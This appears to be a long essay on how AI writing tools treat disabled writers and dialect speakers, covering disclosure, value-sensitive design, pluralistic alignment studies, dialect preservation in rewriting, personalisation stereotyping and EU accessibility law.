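Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, universities must make reasonable adjustments for disabled students and must consider them before introducing a rule. They don't have to adjust a competence standard, meaning the knowledge or skill itself, but this exemption doesn't cover how they test it. After the death of Natasha Abrahart, a physics student, the University of Bristol argued that its oral assessments were a competence standard. The County Court disagreed, and the High Court upheld that finding in 2024. Universities that replace essays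 with oral exams to keep out AI could therefore create a new barrier for people like Leon, who produces two words a minute and could hardly defend a thesis in an hour.

Morgan recommends looking at the University of Sydney's "two-lane" system, which has secure assessments under controlled conditions and open ones where students are expected to learn with AI. The university can then vouch for some work without policing every essay. Disabled students would still need adjustments in the secure lane, such as more time, a different format or an approved tool.

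Approved tools cost money. *Cutting Disabled Students’ Allowance software risks a postcode lottery for students* (Smith, 2026) reports that the British government is considering removing most assistive software from the grant that pays for it. If the government does this, more students may turn to general chatbots just as universities tighten their rules on using chatbots.

### The dispute in newsrooms

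A newspaper must be able to vouch for its reporters' work. A quotation invented by an AI tool harms the person misquoted and misleads readers who can't check it. McIntosh (2026), in *How the Labor Press does – and does not – use AI*, therefore puts accuracy, transparency and readers' trust ahead of the tools' usefulness. Human checking doesn't fully solve the problem, since the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, based on 20 media managers, describes human oversight as increasingly under pressure.

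Disabled writers reply that rules against AI can keep them out of work altogether. In *The Accommodation Was Always Possible*, Way (2026) describes typing by clicking letters on a screen and using speech recognition when he is tired. He belongs to the American actors' and screenwriters' unions, which went on strike in 2023 partly to stop AI from replacing their members. He lost jobs and healthcare because of the strikes, and he complains that the debate ignores people who are union members and also need AI to work. His union colleagues could accept his speech recognition and still object to a studio that generates scripts, but a blanket "no AI" rule bans both.

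Schwartz (2026), in *How to shape newsroom AI policies to accommodate journalists with disabilities*, calls for editors to review and approve the assistive tools that disabled journalists need. Approval protects a reporter from a later accusation, but she may have to tell her boss about her disability to get it. An editor could avoid this by approving tools by function for everybody, such as allowing dictation and spelling correction but not invented quotations. Whoever uses a tool still has to check its output. EDUCAUSE Review's *One-Handed and AI-Augmented* (2026) describes an academic who relied on AI after shoulder surgery and found that it made his work possible but gave him more to verify.

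### Labels, records and private use

Designers can't remove readers' prejudices, but they can influence what readers find out.

| Design | What the reader learns | Whom it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| A label on the finished text | That AI helped, and perhaps how | The writer, to lower ratings and perhaps to questions about a disability |
| A record of the writing process | Which words came from the tool, and when | The writer, whose pauses, errors and deleted thoughts become visible, and anyone named in a deleted draft |
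| Private use | Nothing | The writer, who has no evidence if accused, and the reader, who may rely on a skill the writer lacks |

Labelling AI-assisted writing is honest, and if everyone did it, readers would have less need to guess. But Kadoma and colleagues point to evidence that disclosure doesn't stop people from thinking less of AI-assisted work. Disclosure is riskiest where only disabled people are allowed to use AI, because it also reveals that the writer is disabled. Nadia's label could say "spelling corrected by software", which would probably tell readers what they want to know without mentioning dyslexia.

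A detailed record of how a text was written can clear somebody whom a detector has wrongly flagged. According to Kadoma's team, a log of AI suggestions could show how much the tool contributed, but writers may feel watched. A log of every keystroke would be worse for disabled writers. It could reveal a tremor, and dictated text might appear in one long burst that looks like pasting from a chatbot. A log that recorded only which suggestions the writer accepted, and stayed on her device unless she chose to show it, would expose much less, but it would be weaker evidence because she could have used another program.

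Using AI without disclosing it is reasonable for a message to a friend or a complaint about a broken boiler, where the reader needs the facts and has little claim to know who chose the words. It is harder to defend in an exam. Undisclosed use can also hurt people who used no AI, because readers who know that many writers hide it may start to suspect everyone. Nadia would have the least to hide if her university let all students use spelling help in open assessments, because using it would then reveal nothing about her.

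## How do elicited values become features, defaults and training data?

Designers turn a value into a feature by restating it in steps until an engineer can test it. A university that valued Nadia's privacy, for example, decided that she shouldn't have to reveal her dyslexia to get spelling help, and wrote a rule letting all its students use it. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, calls such a chain a values hierarchy. Values are at the top and are too general to build from. Norms come next and state what respecting a value means in a particular setting. Design requirements are at the bottom, and somebody can check whether a tool meets them.

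In a lecture summarised in the Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), van de Poel used the example of a henhouse. The value is animal welfare, one norm is that hens should have enough living space, and the requirement is at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen. That is less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, so a cage could meet the requirement and still be miserable to live in. An audience member asked whether a designer who cares about welfare should be designing battery cages at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question matters but said his method doesn't cover it.

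The team also has to decide what the value means before it writes any norms. Van de Poel shows this with a health app meant to protect privacy. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little as possible. If it means control, the app needs a screen where people choose who sees what. If it means contextual integrity, the app needs rules that let a diagnosis reach a doctor but not an employer.

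### Three requirements for the complaint tool

After consulting Leon, Joan and Peter, the tenants' charity could write requirements like these. The figures are invented, and the charity would have to defend them to its tenants.

| Value | Norm | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being understood | The letter keeps what the tenant said about where, when and how often | AAVE speakers check 100 letters made from AAVE messages, and other tenants check 100 made from theirs | At least 97 correct in each set |
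| Autonomy | Tenants can find mistakes before they send a letter | Twenty tenants who can't read each check two letters, with one planted error in each | They catch at least 36 of the 40 errors |
| Privacy | The landlord learns only what the tenant chose to tell him | Staff put health details into 200 test accounts and generate a letter from each | No letter contains a detail that the account holder didn't approve |

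The tool that turned "heat be off nights" into "My heating is currently off" would have lost a mark on the first test. The third test can miss leaks. If one letter in a hundred leaked something, a run of 200 letters would still show no leaks about 13% of the time, so the charity would have to keep checking after launch.

Van de Poel calls this approach satisficing, which means setting a minimum for every value. The main alternative is to combine all the values into one score and pick the design with the highest total. The charity should avoid that here, because a tool that told a landlord about somebody's chest infection could still get the highest total if it were very fast.

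### A default that Leon can change

Leon wants to save effort and to control what his letters say. If the charity specifies control as "the tenant approves every sentence", the two values conflict, because he reads print slowly. Van de Poel suggests respecification, which means looking for another reasonable way to specify the value. The charity could instead require the tenant to approve every fact he didn't supply. In a letter of fifteen sentences with three added facts, Leon would have three things to check.

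That would be the default. On the screen that shows the letter, Leon could make one selection to check everything, which he might want for a letter about eviction, and another to send only his own words. A setting three menus down would be of little use to someone who types with his eyes. The charity should also let only Leon change the setting. Otherwise his sister could switch off the check that would have caught her sentence about how he can't cope alone.

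The default works only if the tool can detect what it has added. If the tool misreads "be off nights", it will treat its mistake as a fact Leon supplied and will not ask him about it, so the charity still needs the first test.

### Seven places to put a preference

Suppose ten of the charity's 100 tenants write in AAVE. Eight of them want the tool to leave their grammar alone. The other two want formal English, as do the other 90 tenants. The charity could record these preferences in several places, but whichever it chooses, some of the ten AAVE speakers might not get what they want.

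| Place | What it holds | What happens to the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Interface control | A switch marked "keep my grammar" | The default suits 92 people, and eight have to find the switch |
| System prompt | One hidden instruction for everybody | "Use formal English" suits 92 people and gives eight no choice |
| Personal profile | What the program knows or guesses about a user | If it treats all ten AAVE speakers alike, it pleases eight and gets two wrong |
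| Fine-tuning data | Example letters for further training of a model, one per tenant | A model that always corrects grammar matches 92 of the 100 examples |
| Preference dataset | Marks out of ten for a corrected letter and an uncorrected one | If 92 people give them 8 and 6, and eight give them 2 and 9, the corrected letter wins by 7.5 to 6.2 |
| Community rules | Rules drawn from four focus groups | A rule that only one group proposes disappears if the charity keeps only what most groups want |
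| Community benchmark | 100 test messages, ten of them in AAVE | A tool that gets 88 of the 90 right but only four of the ten scores 92% |

A switch is cheap to add and visible to users. Training data affects every suggestion, including those for people who never open the settings, but changing it is slow and expensive. A small charity that rents a model from a large company can use the first three and can run a benchmark to decide which model to rent.

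### Whose ratings count?

When companies train a model on feedback, they usually combine many people's ratings into one score. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, instead linked each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries described their values, held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers on a slider.

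The team then simulated letting different groups choose one model for everybody. When 100 white Americans chose, the result tended to suit the American population as a whole better than when a representative 100 chose, but it suited non-white Americans worse. Judging by the overall average alone would therefore have favoured the all-white panel. Even the most popular model among Americans was people's first choice only 45% of the time when shown beside three others. The models are obsolete, but the same thing can happen whenever groups disagree about models. PRISM also has nothing from people like Joan, because its participants were English-speaking online workers who had to read and type.

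Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested whether keeping raters' disagreements in the training data works better than settling them by majority vote. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender, and ratings of the same answer differed in 85% of cases. Training on all the ratings reduced toxicity in the fine-tuned models by about 53% more than training on the majority vote. It also left about three times as many ratings to learn from, which could explain some of the gain. A lower toxicity score isn't always an improvement, because toxicity filters have penalised African American Vernacular English and people objecting to slurs.

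Training data that preserves disagreement between raters also preserves their mistakes. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, points out that when two of three raters agree on a post, the third may have different values or may have misread it. A team can find out which by asking more people from the group concerned.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys ways to avoid averaging all raters' preferences together. A developer can train a separate reward model for each cluster of raters. Another method estimates one person's preferences from a handful of choices, by assuming that everybody's taste is a mixture of a few common patterns. This second method would spare Leon a lot of rating. But if the patterns come from people who type quickly and write standard English, there may be no mixture that fits him.

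### Rules and tests from the people affected

Communities can also help write the rules a model follows. In *STELA*, a Google DeepMind study, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held eight focus groups with 44 Americans. Each group consisted of women, Latino people, African Americans or Southeast Asians. Participants discussed doubtful chatbot replies, and the researchers turned their comments into 38 rules.

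The researchers merged points that several groups had made. For example, they turned three similar complaints into a rule that a chatbot should not assume anything about a user's identity, preferences or intentions unless the user has stated it. They also kept rules that mattered to one group. The Latino participants' rule against the term "illegal aliens", for instance, would have lost a vote across the groups.

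The resulting list differs from the ones developers had written in 2023. Rules about impartiality made up 21% of it, but none of the rules Bergman and colleagues examined for Anthropic's Claude or Meta's Llama 2 were about impartiality. Of the Llama 2 rules, 73% were about avoiding harm, compared with 11% of the community's. None of the groups was for disabled people, and the researchers, not the participants, chose the conversations and worded the rules. They also didn't test whether a model that followed the rules would treat participants any better.

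Researchers can turn a community's accounts of harm into a benchmark for language models. For *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) asked 295 LGBTQ+ people which stereotypes had harmed them and built 45,540 pairs of sentences from the answers. Each pair applies the same stereotype to an LGBTQ+ person in one sentence and to a straight or cisgender person in the other. A score of 50 means a model rates the two as equally likely, and a higher score means it favours the sentence that stereotypes the LGBTQ+ person.

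The 20 models averaged 66.5, ranging from 60.0 for sentences with the word "queer" to 75.9 for those about asexual people. One version of GPT-2 had a respectable overall score of 55.8, but it scored 27.2 on sentences about transgender people and 97.3 on those about asexual people. A company that looked only at the overall score would have missed one of the worst results in the study.

Further training on tweets about LGBTQ+ issues lowered the average score of 16 models to 49.5, compared with 57.2 after training on news articles. Felkner and colleagues take this as evidence for using a community's own words. The average is again misleading, though, because individual models ended up with scores from 36.7 to 70.3. These models are also small and old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Asking people what has hurt them and then testing models for it would work just as well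 for disability or dialect.

### Keeping the writer's own words

Developers can also ask a model to preserve a writer's style. Navneet and colleagues compared three rewriting instructions on five small models, counting how many markers of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English survived. Asking the models to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions" cut the erasure of these markers by 29% compared with asking for professional and grammatical text.

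A neutral request to improve clarity and grammar, with no mention of professionalism or culture, cut erasure by 19%, about two-thirds of that gain. A company could therefore get most of the benefit by not making "more professional" the default.

In the model that erased the most markers, the preservation instruction also increased cases in which a word survived but lost its social meaning, from 8% to 23%. For example, "kindly" marks respect for a superior in Indian English but can end up as ordinary politeness. The main measure still counts such words as preserved.

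A stricter remedy works during decoding, when the model generates each word. Navneet and colleagues tagged the markers in a text and constrained the model to copy them into its output. This cut erasure by 47% on 200 texts, and the rewrites kept their meaning about as well as before. In another trial, the model generated five versions and a program selected the one with the best balance of meaning and markers, which cut erasure by 31%.

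Professional rewriting erased 53% of markers, and even the best of these results, a 47% cut, would only lower that to about 28%. Copying works only for expressions that somebody has listed. It would protect "do the needful", but no list could cover every sentence built like "heat be off nights". It may also protect too much, since an engineer writing to Chicago may want "do the needful" removed. A better tool would let her mark the words she wants to keep, or learn them from the changes she undoes.

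### Telling people that an AI has values

Another approach is to tell users more about the model without changing it. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues had 149 people in India and the United States write with autocomplete from GPT-4o. Some first saw a bar chart of "the AI's values", such as its ratings of the importance of family, work and religion. The researchers based the chart on the model's responses to 15 survey questions.

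Reliance, meaning the share of the finished text that came from the AI, fell by 20% on average across three versions of the chart. Only one version made a statistically significant difference. People who saw the plain chart before answering a survey about their own values took 24% of their text from the AI, compared with 36% for people who saw no chart. The chart reduced reliance less when people took the survey first or saw their own values beside the AI's. The researchers suggest that the comparison may have made the AI seem more like a person.

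The result is less certain than it looks, because the test treats each person's two texts as if different people had written them. It's also unclear what participants were reacting to. They may have become warier of the whole tool. They probably weren't spotting and rejecting biased suggestions, since most of the suggestions were neutral on the values in the chart.

That might help someone in Pune who would otherwise accept "pizza" without thinking, but it would not help Leon, who needs the suggestions more than most people do. It also does not show that a chart protects people's opinions, which shifted in the earlier experiments even when researchers warned participants about the bias.

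### Profiles, memory and guesses

A program that has details about its user can avoid relying on an average, but it may rely on a stereotype instead. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models' answers to 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, with the real answers of 1,000 people. The models were given details such as each person's age, education and occupation.

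The details improved the match for five of the models, though GPT-5.1's correlation rose only from 0.58 to 0.61. But for 81% of people, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to their demographic group's typical answers than their own answers were. Another group member's answers would be closer about 50% of the time.

Some stereotyping is unavoidable. If all you know about a man is his age and job, the typical answer is your best guess. The harm comes when a program acts on that guess as if he had said it himself. Zhong and colleagues also gave the models conversations, most of them AI-generated, in place of the profiles. GPT-5.1's answers became less stereotyped, with its figure falling from 81% to 32%, but they matched people's real answers slightly less well than when it had no information about them.

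This can happen even when users don't fill in a profile. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a mention of Kwanzaa, or slang such as "no cap", can push a model's recommendations towards what it associates with a group. The researchers found a signal inside the model that tracks this shift, which might eventually let developers reduce it. Until then, a tool that doesn't correct Leon's grammar could still be making inferences about him from it.

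Memory features add a privacy problem. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) studied disabled adults using assistants that carry information between conversations. Participants were relieved not to have to explain themselves each time, but details about their disabilities also turned up where they didn't belong. How much they disclosed depended on whether they had the assistant or the company behind it in mind as the recipient.

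Some autistic people interviewed by Wohn and colleagues suggested comparing a model's answers with and without a mention of autism, but that means more work for the user. A tool could generate both answers itself and ask which one the user prefers.

For most writing tools, the safest design is probably a short list of preferences that the user can see and edit, with a separate list for each kind of reader. Ruth's might contain "never suggest 'differently abled'". Anyone who reads her list can still guess why she wrote it, so the program should keep it on her device where possible and not pass it to her employer along with the email.

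### What makers have to do

Since 28 June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has required companies to make certain consumer products and services accessible in the EU, including computers, smartphones, e-books, online shops and communications services such as email. The Act probably covers Ruth's email program if consumers in the EU can use it. A separate writing assistant isn't on the list, although the online shop that sells it is. The Act exempts service providers with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in annual turnover or assets.

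The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to meet the same accessibility rules. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants, but generally not software that helps somebody write an application. This duty was originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for systems like applicant-ranking software, so a company should check which timetable is in force. The Act also requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and to do so accessibly, which for Joan would mean saying it aloud.

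The other two documents are voluntary. In 2015 W3C, the organisation that sets web standards, published version 2.0 of its Authoring Tool Accessibility Guidelines, which cover software for making web content. Under these guidelines, authors should be able to either undo a change or confirm it beforehand. If a tool suggests a description for a picture that lacks one during editing, the author must be able to accept, change or reject it before it goes in. The guidelines predate LLM writing tools, but a company could easily apply the same rule to a rewritten sentence.

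IEEE 7000, a standard from an international engineering association, is the closest of the four to value-sensitive design. It came out in 2021, and the International Organization for Standardization adopted it in 2022. A company that follows it identifies the people a system affects, explores and ranks their values, and turns them into what the standard calls ethical value requirements. In October 2024 the City of Vienna announced that it would use a method based on the standard to improve its web portal.

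The accessibility rules cover whether Ruth can operate her email program but not the words it suggests for describing her, so a company could meet all of them and go on suggesting "differently abled". IEEE 7000 would at least require the company to consider how its suggestions affect her and to trace its requirements back to values, though the company could still set the pass mark too low.
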